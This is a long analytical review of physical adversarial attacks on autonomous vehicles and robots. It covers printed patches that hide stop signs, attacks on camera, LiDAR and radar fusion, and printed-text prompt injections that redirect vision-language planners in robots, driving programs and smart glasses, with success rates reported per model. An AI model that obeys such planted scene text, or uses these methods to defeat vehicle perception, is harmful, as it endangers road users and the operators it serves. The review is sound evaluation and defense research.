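Averaged over all three hiding attacks, the model predicts a success rate of 12.6 percent against unfamiliar detectors, compared with 39.1 percent per frame. The commercial cars missed altered stop signs in 16.7 percent of combinations. Wang, Xie and colleagues think the general similarity between their model and the car tests suggests that memory may be a major reason for the low success rates on real cars. But only two of the cars recognized stop signs, and one of them had no spatial memory, so the agreement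 may be due to chance.

### When the chances are not independent

Multiplying the segments' success rates assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each segment. This is doubtful for a printed sign, because the print, the detector and usually the light stay the same throughout the approach. If glare washes out the pattern in one segment, it may well do so in the next.

If all three segments in the example with *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 3 succeed or fail together, the hiding and appearing attacks each work in half of all approaches. The system-level rate then equals *x* for both, and the 75-point gap between them disappears. Dependence can also widen the gap. If every approach includes at least one success and one failure, hiding never works and appearing always does. A 50 percent success rate in every segment is therefore consistent with a rate of 0 to 50 percent for hiding and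 50 to 100 percent for appearing.

The paper concludes that, with equal success in each segment, an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack. This holds however the segments depend on each other, because a hiding attack must succeed in every segment of an approach, while an appearing attack needs to succeed in at least one. The size of the advantage does depend on the independence assumption.

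The rooftop tests allow a rough check of whether segments are independent. The 28 combinations that always failed are little help, because nearly every hiding attack would also fail if segments were independent. The two that always succeeded are harder to explain under independence. At 5 mph, a car takes about nine seconds to cover 20 meters. If C2, the car that missed the signs, can normally detect a stop sign over that distance and needs one second to store it, each attack had to succeed in nine segments per run, or 27 in all. For even a 50 percent chance of that, *x* would have to be about 97.5 percent, yet the same attacks had hidden signs from unfamiliar academic detectors in fewer than half of the frames.

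Either C2's detector was exceptionally easy to fool with those two signs, or its misses were strongly linked. Either way, multiplying average rates from other detectors would have predicted that the two attacks would almost certainly fail, but both worked every time. Testers could measure the link between misses directly by recording whole approaches and reporting how often the attack succeeded from start to finish, along with the average success rate at each distance.

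### Recent trials of whole systems

Few trials since then have used full-sized vehicles, but several have measured what happens after the detector fails. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) used a small indoor test car and varied how long a patch suppressed detection of a stop sign. They counted late braking as a failure. With no defense, the car failed to stop properly in 50 percent of trials with a half-second attack, 90 percent with a one-second attack and 100 percent with a three-second attack. The detector missed the sign in about 15 to 19 frames per second in each case, so the length of the interruption made the difference. The attack always began after the car had detected the sign and covered the critical period for braking, so a car that remembered where the sign was might have stopped anyway.

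*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of speed in a simulated trial of a defense that continually varies the detector. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car's performance worsened rapidly as speed increased. Both versions of the defense prevented every missed stop up to 35 km/h, and one also did so at 40 km/h.

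How often the car ran the stop sign also depended on how closely the researchers matched the patch's lightness to the scene's. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops when they adjusted the lightness 60 percent of the way, and somewhere above 10 percent when they adjusted it fully. Lighting had also affected frame-level results in the REAP benchmark.

Wu, Guo and colleagues also reduced how often the car analyzed an image, from 20 times per second to as few as five. How often the undefended car missed a stop depended mainly on its speed and much less on this rate. If every frame were an independent chance to detect the sign, analyzing a quarter as many frames should have made missed stops more common. The result suggests that when the detector misses the sign in one frame, it usually misses it in neighboring frames too. However, the simulated car reused its latest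 detection between updates, which may have made up for some of the lost frames.

The same team's outdoor test shows why a high peak rate is weak evidence of whether a car will brake. Starting 20 meters away, a vehicle-mounted camera approached a real stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect until 12 meters, then hid the sign in 78 percent of frames from 12 to 8 meters, 100 percent from 8 to 4 meters, and 46 percent within 4 meters. A car with spatial memory would have stored the sign before the patch started to work. The test covered only the camera and detector, so it didn't measure whether a car would have stopped.

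### Commands that never reach the wheels

Later stages can correct errors other than a detector's. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested patches in the CARLA simulator against TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving programs that turn camera images into driving commands. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. For TCP, the researchers repeated the test three times with the same result, and a patch of random noise did not stop the car.

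Patches meant to steer the car off course failed at first, even though they misled the neural networks. TCP's network output a left turn into the opposing lane, but the program checked the turn against the next GPS point on its route and overrode it. In a test of the network alone, this would have counted as a successful attack. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane. NEAT kept to its course even without such rules, probably because of how its controller converts planned positions into steering. The team estimates that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town.

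These programs also show that how well a whole driving system resists an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A rule that compares the planned direction with a route can detect a wrong turn, but not a stop. The case study covers only two locations, and the researchers turned off realistic lighting for the patches, so it is better evidence for the comparison between stopping and steering than for any general failure rate.

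Tests of the whole driving program still need a sensible definition of success. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four planners that choose a path from camera images. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture achieved a 100 percent attack success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate. *Off the Rails* calls that success spurious. The adversarial patch scored 100 percent against all four planners, but the largest increases in collision rate were only about 17 percentage points, such as from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. Those percentages would match two and four collisions in 12 scenes, so the increase would be two collisions.

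A simulated car can also drift off course without any attack, so *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in an unattacked run from the deviation under attack. This is the same benign baseline used for missed signs, applied to the car's path. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the average excess over a window of consecutive steps is above a threshold, which makes a momentary wobble less likely to count.

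### A half-second error that triggered braking

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., September 2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the images from two lenses. Repeating patterns can make the software match the wrong parts of the two images, so that a real obstacle seems closer or farther away than it is. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the attack made an obstacle appear up to 20 meters farther away or up to 12 meters closer.

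In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The team also showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack is feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and ran tests both in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. Because the pattern was projected rather than printed, the result doesn't show how well digital attacks survive printing.

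The stereo-camera test supports the idea that a false obstacle can cause a wrong driving decision in much less time than a hidden sign. Half a second of missed detection made the small car in *RACF* fail only half the time, and a commercial car with spatial memory could have ignored the interruption. An emergency braking system that waited several seconds to confirm an obstacle, however, would often brake too late. But the two trials used different vehicles and kinds of error, and the stereo-camera test shows that the attack can work, not how often it would.

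The attack did not rely on adversarial machine learning, and the weakness appeared in both traditional matching algorithms and neural networks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defenses ineffective and proposed one that detects ambiguous matches and suppresses the resulting depth errors. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that such errors "can also happen naturally", for example when a camera faces the regular stripes of a fence. To find out how much braking an attacker adds, a tester would have to record how often the same vehicle brakes for ordinary fences.

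## Does combining sensors prevent the failure?

In tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a single projected pattern misled both lenses of a stereo camera, which uses only one kind of sensor. Radar and LiDAR instead send out radio waves or laser pulses and measure distance from the reflections. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a flat sticker can mislead a camera while barely affecting LiDAR, because it changes an object's colors but not its shape.

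Combining sensors may not prevent the failure, because a single object may disturb several sensors at once. Many researchers have treated sensor fusion as a general defense, arguing that if an attack leaves at least one sensor untouched, some fusion method could rely on that sensor to correct the error. Even then, the car may use a fusion method that doesn't correct it.

The argument for combining sensors also applies better to obstacles than to signs. LiDAR can detect a metal plate at the roadside but captures little of what is printed on it. It might identify a stop sign by its octagonal outline, but only the camera can read the number on a speed limit sign. The dashboard tests of sign recognition in commercial cars therefore provide little evidence about sensor fusion.

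### Where the data come together

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages at which a system can combine sensor data. Early fusion combines the raw data, or simple features that a network has extracted from them, before any further processing. In middle fusion, separate networks process each sensor's data, and the system then merges their features. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until near the end, then combines the predictions or high-level features. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead count all merging of features as early fusion.

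The stage matters because it determines how far a camera error can spread. If each sensor produces its own list of objects, a sticker can corrupt only the camera's list. If the system merges features, the error enters a shared calculation. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network in which each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features:

fused feature under attack = clean fused feature + (weight of the camera feature × change in the camera feature)

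The LiDAR features are still correct, but adding them to the camera features does not remove the camera's error. The error's effect depends on weights the network learned during training.

A system that compares each sensor's finished list of obstacles needs a rule for when the lists disagree. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss an obstacle 80 percent of the time, and the LiDAR independently misses it 5 percent of the time. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss it 4 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.05). A car that brakes only when both report it will miss it 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than with the camera alone. But braking on either report makes it easier to stop the car with a fake obstacle, because fooling one sensor is enough. Designers who want to prevent needless braking therefore have a reason to require agreement, even though this weakens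 protection against attacks that hide real obstacles.

### Objects that disturb both sensors

In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested the assumption that an attack can't reach every sensor. They used solid objects whose shape affected both the camera image and the LiDAR readings. They attacked the detection programs in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, both of which use late fusion. The table shows the study's four main tests.

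| Test | Real sensors used | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rendered into recorded street scenes, 100 per object type | None during the test | Always detected | Missed more than 91% of the time |
| Full-size object on a road | LiDAR on a vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road in a laboratory | Phone camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
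| Apollo driving in a simulator | None | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In a further rendered test, random changes of a similar size hid a traffic cone only 8 percent of the time, so the specific shape mattered. The physical tests support the rendered result, but neither reproduces it on a road with both sensors. The team lost access to the vehicle before testing the camera side, and the vehicle test used an older LiDAR program and a different type of object from the later tests. In the miniature test, all 20 positions lay within a 6-centimeter square. At full scale, that square would be about 40 centimeters wide and the sensors 3 to 3.5 meters away. The 20 trials therefore cover nearly the same view and provide little evidence about a car approaching from a distance.

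In the simulator, neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected the altered cone in any frame, so Apollo's fusion rules had no disagreement to resolve. The 100 percent collision rate shows that fusion can't recover an object that no sensor has detected, but it doesn't show how the same rules would handle a sticker that fools only the camera. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound might stop a real car, although they cite a study in which such systems failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes.

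*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a much larger sample but did not build a physical object. It used recorded camera and LiDAR data, rendering an object onto the roofs of 12,284 vehicles from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and 77,818 from the XENITH collection. An attack succeeded if the detector lost a vehicle it had previously found or reported at least one that wasn't there. The table gives the success rates.

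| Detector | Object on the roof | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | Designed against LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Random shape and colors | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Designed against the LiDAR side | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Designed against the camera side | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Designed against both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector harder to attack through its LiDAR data, but the camera input was easier to attack than the LiDAR. On XENITH, the object designed to attack only the camera input worked almost as well as the one designed to attack both. The fused detector was much more vulnerable than the LiDAR-only one on XENITH but only slightly more vulnerable on KITTI, so how much vulnerability a camera adds depends heavily on the dataset.

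Some of the vehicles counted as hidden may still have been detected, because Tu and colleagues counted a detection as a miss unless its box closely matched the vehicle's true outline. The attack was also much less effective on unfamiliar data. When the team tested the object made with each dataset on the other dataset, the success rates were only 17 and 18 percent.

Training the detector on attacked examples cut the attack's success rate on XENITH from 49.8 to 15.0 percent, and changes to the image network brought it down to 10.8 percent. This defense worked better against missed vehicles than against false detections. Tu and colleagues trace many of the false detections to the fusion step, which can match a pixel on the rooftop object with a LiDAR point far behind it.

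### Changing only the camera image

Solid objects are a harder test of fusion than stickers because they can disturb the LiDAR as well as the camera. Cheng and colleagues used flat patches in white-box attacks on six camera-LiDAR models and one camera-only model, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. All six fusion models merged data or features rather than separate lists of detected objects.

In the main test, the researchers rendered a patch onto the back of a vehicle in a recorded drive. The fusion models' average confidence in detecting that vehicle fell by 79 percent, from 0.728 to 0.156, while the camera-only model's confidence fell by 90 percent, from 0.955 to 0.095. The study counted a detection as valid only at a confidence of 0.3 or above. Fusion made the drop smaller, but all six fusion models still fell below that threshold on average.

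Protection also varied between fusion models. One lost 89 percent of its confidence, almost as much as the camera-only model, while another lost 69 percent. These results come from one vehicle in one drive of 260 frames, and the team used half of those frames to make the patch. Because the comparison includes a single camera-only model, the difference between 79 and 90 percent may partly reflect other features of the models.

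A patch on the road surface reduced the overall detection scores of two fusion models by 57 and 38 percent but barely affected the other four or the camera-only model. Both vulnerable models processed images with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of a picture. When the researchers retrained one of them with a network that focuses on smaller areas, its sensitivity to changes in the image became more concentrated on the objects. The choice of image network can therefore affect a model's vulnerability as much as the presence of LiDAR.

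Distance limited this attack too. In tests on one of the vulnerable models, the road patch cut the detection score by 59 percent from 9 meters away, but by less than 1 percent from 10 meters. The patch would have barely affected a moving car's detection until the car was close to it.

Cheng and colleagues also printed the road patch and photographed three people near it with a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in the recording. One of the vulnerable models detected them with an average confidence of 0.672 without the patch, almost the same as the 0.673 for the original pedestrians, so the substitution seems to have worked. With the patch, average confidence fell to 0.217.

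This is better evidence than a purely digital test because the researchers printed the patch and photographed it. But the LiDAR had never scanned the people or the street in the photographs. The researchers also used a stationary view and a model they already knew was vulnerable to this kind of patch.

### How much fused models rely on the camera

In their camera-radar study, Zhou and colleagues tested two models that detect objects and three that estimate depth, the distance to each part of the scene. They altered one sensor's data at a time in nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings. The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs, such as dirt on a lens might cause, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens. In the radar data, they gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones.

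None of these was a printed patch, which covers part of the image with a pattern designed to fool the network. A blur affects the whole image, so the results measure how much the models depend on a clear camera image, not how often a patch would succeed.

The table compares vertical motion blur with two of the strongest radar perturbations. Each figure is the change from the model's own clean result, because the clean results differ between the camera and radar tests. Performance is worse when a detector's detection score falls or a depth model's average error rises.

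| Model and measure | Mildest camera blur | Strongest camera blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN, detection score | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA, depth error | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN, depth error | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

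The paper lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower clean error. The 251 percent increase highlighted in the paper's text comes from the worst-affected model.

The severity of a blur and of a radar error can't be measured on a common scale, so the size of the gap partly reflects the settings the researchers chose. Still, removing 70 percent of the radar points is a severe change, and it made little difference to any model. Zhou and colleagues explain that radar provides few points and that the models filter them heavily. Detectors of this kind often use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This screens out false radar points, but it may also prevent the detector from using radar to find an object the camera missed.

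The scores may understate how much the detectors' performance fell in front of the car. At full strength, seven of the eight camera perturbations lowered RADIANT's score from 0.363 on clean images to nearly the same value, between 0.270 and 0.272. The team altered only the front camera's images, and the nuScenes cars carry six cameras. If the score includes objects seen by the other five, it could not fall much further even if the front view became useless. This would also explain why moderate blur harmed the detectors almost as much as the strongest blur.

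### Less vulnerable than which system?

Whether fusion lowers an attack's success rate depends on the system it replaces. Adding LiDAR to a camera seems to help somewhat, judging by the 79 and 90 percent drops in confidence that Cheng and colleagues measured. The camera-radar study doesn't allow the same comparison because it did not test the blurs on camera-only models.

A flat patch can be more dangerous to a system that combines a camera with LiDAR than to one that uses LiDAR alone. Adding a camera to DeepInteraction, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, raised its published detection score only from 0.692 to 0.699. Yet a patch that changed only the camera image cut the model's confidence in the target vehicle by 83 percent. The patch would probably have had almost no effect on a LiDAR-only version. Removing the camera isn't a practical defense, though, because a car with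 only LiDAR could not read signs or traffic lights.

LiDAR isn't a safe fallback against every attack either. In a simulation from *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), false LiDAR data alone hid up to 99 of 100 cars from one fusion model.

None of these studies found that fusion removed the threat. But the camera-only attacks all targeted models that merge data or features during at least part of their processing. A late-fusion system that relies on an undisturbed LiDAR could do much better against a sticker. Cheng and colleagues point out that Apollo gave LiDAR results more weight, which should help, but they did not test their patches on it. This is a large gap in the evidence, since their paper describes late fusion as the usual design in publicly available driving systems at the time.

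### Trials on real vehicles

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest public test of a complete set of sensors. The researchers used one type of object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together, and ran experiments on a real autonomous-vehicle testbed. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Robophilosophy, two small objects could continuously hide a target vehicle from the testbed's perception system. This is good evidence that an attack on all three sensors is feasible outside a simulator, but it doesn't establish how often a flat patch would work or how a commercial vehicle would respond.

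Such trials are rare. A survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven examined attacks on fusion systems, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen studies proposed multi-sensor defenses, often without evidence that they would stop the attack in question. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the shortage of physical trials partly to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Academic researchers also have little access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles.

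Newer work has not filled the gap. Khan and colleagues' own demonstration inserted false pedestrians into recorded camera and LiDAR data, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) digitally simulated a coordinated attack on both sensors in the same way. Both studies tested only how perception software responds to false readings, and assumed that an attacker could produce those readings with physical equipment. The camera-radar study was also entirely digital.

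No published trial appears to report how often a printed patch defeats a commercial vehicle that detects obstacles by combining a camera with radar or LiDAR. Manufacturers may have run such trials privately. Outsiders could measure the result without seeing the software, much as Wang and colleagues did with dashboard displays. They could count how often a car brakes for a soft dummy obstacle with an adversarial patch, with a plain patch and with no patch. That would give the failure rate of the whole vehicle, but it would not show which sensor had prevented a collision.

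## Printed text and vision-language models

Radar and LiDAR offer little protection against a misleading sign, because only the camera can read it. Some robots, driving programs and smart glasses now pass camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. Such a model can treat a notice in the scene as a label or an instruction. A printed-text attack exploits this with words that a person could also read.

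The weakness has been known since at least 2021, when Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions, could classify a picture by text added to it rather than by its content. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a forerunner of attacks on robots. The text only made CLIP produce a wrong label, but newer models can turn the text they read into a plan for a machine.

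### Legibility as the limit

An adversarial patch often relies on exact colors and fine shapes, which is why many patches lose much of their effect when printed. Text should lose less, because a word printed in slightly the wrong shade of red is still the same word, and people design lettering to stay readable in different sizes, inks and light. If a model can read the text, the attack has a chance of working, so the main physical limits should be small letters, steep angles, blur and darkness.

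The broadest evidence for this comes from SCAM, a benchmark by Westerhoff and colleagues that tested 99 models. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, misleading text lowered the models' accuracy by 26 percent on average, and text added by software had about the same effect as real handwriting. Few studies of patches have found such close agreement. But SCAM measures how well models recognize objects in pictures, and a robot that misnames an object may still carry out its task.

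Legible text doesn't always work, either. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) shows a driving program that correctly stopped for pedestrians even though the image contained a clearly readable sign with an instruction to go. An attack can therefore succeed at most as often as its text is legible, and its actual success rate depends on how much the text influences the model's output relative to the task and the rest of the scene.

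### A ground robot and two simulators

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of simulated and real conditions. The researchers tested printed-text attacks in a simulated city, in simulated indoor spaces, and on a small ground robot that sent camera images to a model and received movement commands. The robot tests used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, two early Gemini models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B.

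On navigation tasks, the attack's success rate across six models ranged from 80 to 98 percent on the robot, 73 to 98 percent in the outdoor simulator and 71 to 98 percent in the indoor one. The averages were 93.5 percent on the robot, 93.8 percent outdoors and 89.0 percent indoors. On these figures alone, simulation predicted the success rate on the robot very well.

The agreement broke down at steep angles. The table averages the rates for the six models, with 0 degrees meaning a head-on view.

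| Viewing angle | Outdoor simulator | Indoor simulator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 89.8% | 97.2% | 91.5% |
| 20° | 84.0% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 45° | 55.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| 60° | 40.8% | 53.8% | 14.7% |

Up to 45 degrees, the attack's average success rate on the robot was between the averages for the two simulators, but at 60 degrees it was far below both. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 12 percent of the time on the robot, compared with 61 percent in the outdoor simulator and 76 percent in the indoor one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with 31 percent on the robot compared with 18 and 32 percent in the simulators.

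Ling and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as "highly robust to variations in viewpoint" in the real world. That description is fair up to 45 degrees but not at 60, where no model's rate exceeded 31 percent and four of the six were at 15 percent or lower.

The simulated and real tests differed in more than the camera, which limits the comparison. The robot was navigating, while the paper doesn't name the task in the simulated angle test. The head-on rates in the outdoor simulator match the paper's question-answering results almost exactly and differ from its navigation results, which suggests that the simulated test used question answering. The scenes were also different, and the paper doesn't establish that the text filled the same share of the image. Some of the gap at 60 degrees may therefore come from the task or the size of the text. Isolating the effect of simulation would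 require rebuilding one of the robot's real rooms in the simulator and repeating the same task there.

### Readable to whom?

Ten volunteers rated how readable the text was under each condition, from 1 (unrecognizable) to 5 (very clear). At 60 degrees they found the simulated and real text about equally readable, with an average rating of 3 for each, but the models' responses were very different.

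The robot tests include two other conditions that also scored 3 on the five-point scale for human readability. At night, the attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on average across the six models. At four meters it succeeded 60 percent of the time, and at 60 degrees only 15 percent. The scale is coarse, but differences this large suggest that human readability is a poor guide to what a model can read. Asking each model to transcribe the text in the same photographs would have shown whether it had failed to read the words or had read them and carried on with its task.

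The success rate on the robot fell sharply with distance. With GPT-4o, it was 93 percent at one meter, 82 percent at three and 36 percent at five. The average for the six models fell from 93 percent at one meter to 23 percent at five. In the simulators, the researchers didn't vary distance but the share of the image filled by the object carrying the text, from 13 percent down to 3 percent. At 3 percent, GPT-4o's rate was 8 percent outdoors and 38 percent indoors. These figures can't be matched to a distance in meters without knowing how much of the robot's image the object filled. As with printed patches, the result at five meters doesn't apply to a larger sign.

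The robot also drove over a smooth floor, a brick and stone road, and uneven grass, which shook the camera by different amounts. Average attack success fell from 92 percent on the floor to 77 percent on the road and 41 percent on the grass. Few patch tests provide as much evidence about a moving camera, but the surroundings changed along with the surface, so blur may not account for the whole drop.

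All the robot's rates are harder to interpret because Ling and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or give a benign baseline. They counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's reply. If that word is an ordinary command such as "stop", a navigating robot will sometimes produce it with no attack present.

### Signs tested on new images and on paper

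Burbano and colleagues did measure a baseline. They tested signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with publicly available weights. The three tasks were choosing a safe rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, finding a particular police car from the air, and choosing a car's next action. The researchers designed each sign to work on many images, then tested it on scenes they hadn't used in the design. The table gives the share of images in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

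| Task and model | Images used in design | New images | New images, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Landing, InternVL | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Police car, GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Police car, InternVL | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving, InternVL | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

The signs worked almost as well on new images as on the old ones against GPT-4o, which almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign. InternVL's success rates overstate the signs' effect. In the driving task, the model gave the attacker's answer for a third of new images with no sign, so adding the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points.

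The researchers then printed signs and photographed them with the front camera of a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs were meant to make the model command the vehicle to move forward. GPT-4o gave the forward command 87.8 percent of the time when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5 percent when it was beside the route, compared with 4.3 percent without a sign. With InternVL, the rates were 54.3 and 42.1 percent, against a baseline of 17.4 percent. The photographs covered different lighting and positions, but the paper gives no trial counts for them, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge.

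Printing did not visibly weaken the attack. The printed signs' success rates against GPT-4o were higher than the 81.9 percent measured on new images in the digital driving task. But the tests differed in more than printing. The digital test used six camera views of city traffic and several possible target commands, while the printed test used one obstacle and one target command. The researchers designed the printed signs on photographs of the robot's own surroundings but don't report how well the signs worked on those photographs before printing, so readers can't calculate any loss from printing.

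For the baseline photographs, which had no attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the comparison changes both the words and the presence of a sign. A sign with neutral words would have separated the two effects.

The same paper roughly compares text with an adversarial patch. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5 percent of the image raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0 to 10 percent, and one covering 64 percent raised it to 40 percent. Text was more effective while covering far less of the image. However, the team tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA 1.6, and did not print them, so the comparison doesn't show whether text survives printing better than a patch does.

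### Reading a note and obeying it

Even at close range, a printed note's success depends on more than legibility. Samarakoon and colleagues tested such notes on a robot arm's sorting task. They placed one of 20 printed notes, or a neutral one, on a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and colored baskets, and photographed the scene from above. A model received the photograph and an operator's command, and returned a plan naming an item and a basket. The attack succeeded if the plan matched the attacker's intended result.

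The team ran 5,670 trials on three models. The attack notes succeeded 27.0 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The neutral control note never produced an attacker's result, so the effect depended on what the notes said and not just on the presence of text.

Each plan included a short explanation, which the researchers searched for references to the note. Of the successful attacks, 99.9 percent came with an explanation that mentioned it. But the models often mentioned the note and still followed the operator. The success rate is therefore close to the product of two others:

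attack success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the model obeys it

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys it once mentioned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attack had similar success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. Gemini referred to the note more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to follow the note when it referred to it. A defense that works on one model may work less well on the other. When the researchers told the models to ignore text in the scene, the attack's success rate fell to 0.3 percent on Gemini but only to 6.7 percent on GPT-4o.

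The researchers treat a mention as a sign that the model paid attention to the note, but the data don't establish this. The requested format put the explanation after the chosen item and basket, so it may have been a justification added after the choice. A model could also have read the note, dismissed it and left it out of a brief explanation. It is more accurate to say that models almost always mentioned a note when they obeyed it, but many mentions were of notes they didn't obey.

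The average rates depend heavily on the mix of notes. Five of the 20 never worked on any model, while another group of five succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. One note worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands but never on GPT-4o. The operator's most detailed command, which spelled out the full sorting rule, had the highest attack success rate on all three models, reaching 41.2 percent on Gemini.

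The 5,670 trials also used only 63 photographs, with ten repeats of each combination of photograph, command and model. The camera and the note stayed in the same place throughout. The experiment is good evidence about how models respond to legible print, but it doesn't test distance, angle or blur, and it has no digital version for comparison.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found an even wider gap between how often models read text and how often they act on it. They digitally added text to images and gave seven models a user's instruction that conflicted with that text. Most of the models detected the added text more than 80 percent of the time. Yet in one set of tests, misleading text changed GPT-4o's plans in only 8.0 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 5.5 percent, and GPT-5's in none.

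In the tests where GPT-5 appeared to resist attacks perfectly, it also acted on helpful warnings only 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for GPT-4o. A model that ignores all text in a scene would be safe from every printed-text attack, but it would also ignore a road-closure sign. Masking has the same trade-off. When Samarakoon and colleagues used software to cover all text before the image reached the model, no attack succeeded, but a robot with this defense couldn't read a medicine label.

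### The same model, 95 percent or zero

Attack success rates for a single model can differ widely between studies. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested text attacks on smart glasses, which can describe surroundings or give directions to a wearer with poor sight. They placed printed text in real indoor spaces and took more than 200 photographs through Meta's glasses. Across six tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 26.2 percent of the time at one meter, 4.8 percent at two meters and never at 2.5 meters. On the ground robot, attacks on the same model succeeded 91 percent of the time at two meters.

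Both studies also include a task called navigation. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 95 percent of the time on the robot and never with the glasses. This difference is partly due to scoring. The robot study counted any reply that contained the target word. In the glasses study, the model had to give the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign, so a reply that warned the wearer about the text on the sign didn't count. The texts, their size in the image and the questions also differed, so the two rates reflect the tests more than how vulnerable GPT-4o is.

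The abstract of *Devil in the Lens* gives success rates of up to 96 percent in simulation and 60 percent in the real world. For the simulated tests, the team added text to existing pictures, many of them from public collections, so the scenes differed from those photographed for the real-world tests. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how much printing and photography weaken the attack. The paper also reports real-world rates above 60 percent. With one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the printed attacks succeeded every time on three of the six tasks in bright photographs taken within two meters.

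Most of the rates for individual tasks are multiples of about 3.8 percent, so each task probably used about 26 photographs. If so, success in all 26 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89 percent, by the method used for the commercial car tests. With the same model, success across all the tasks fell from 66.7 percent at one meter to 28.6 percent at 2.5 meters, while dim light and a 45-degree view each lowered it by less than ten percentage points. Success in the robot study also fell steeply with distance and only slightly in darkness.

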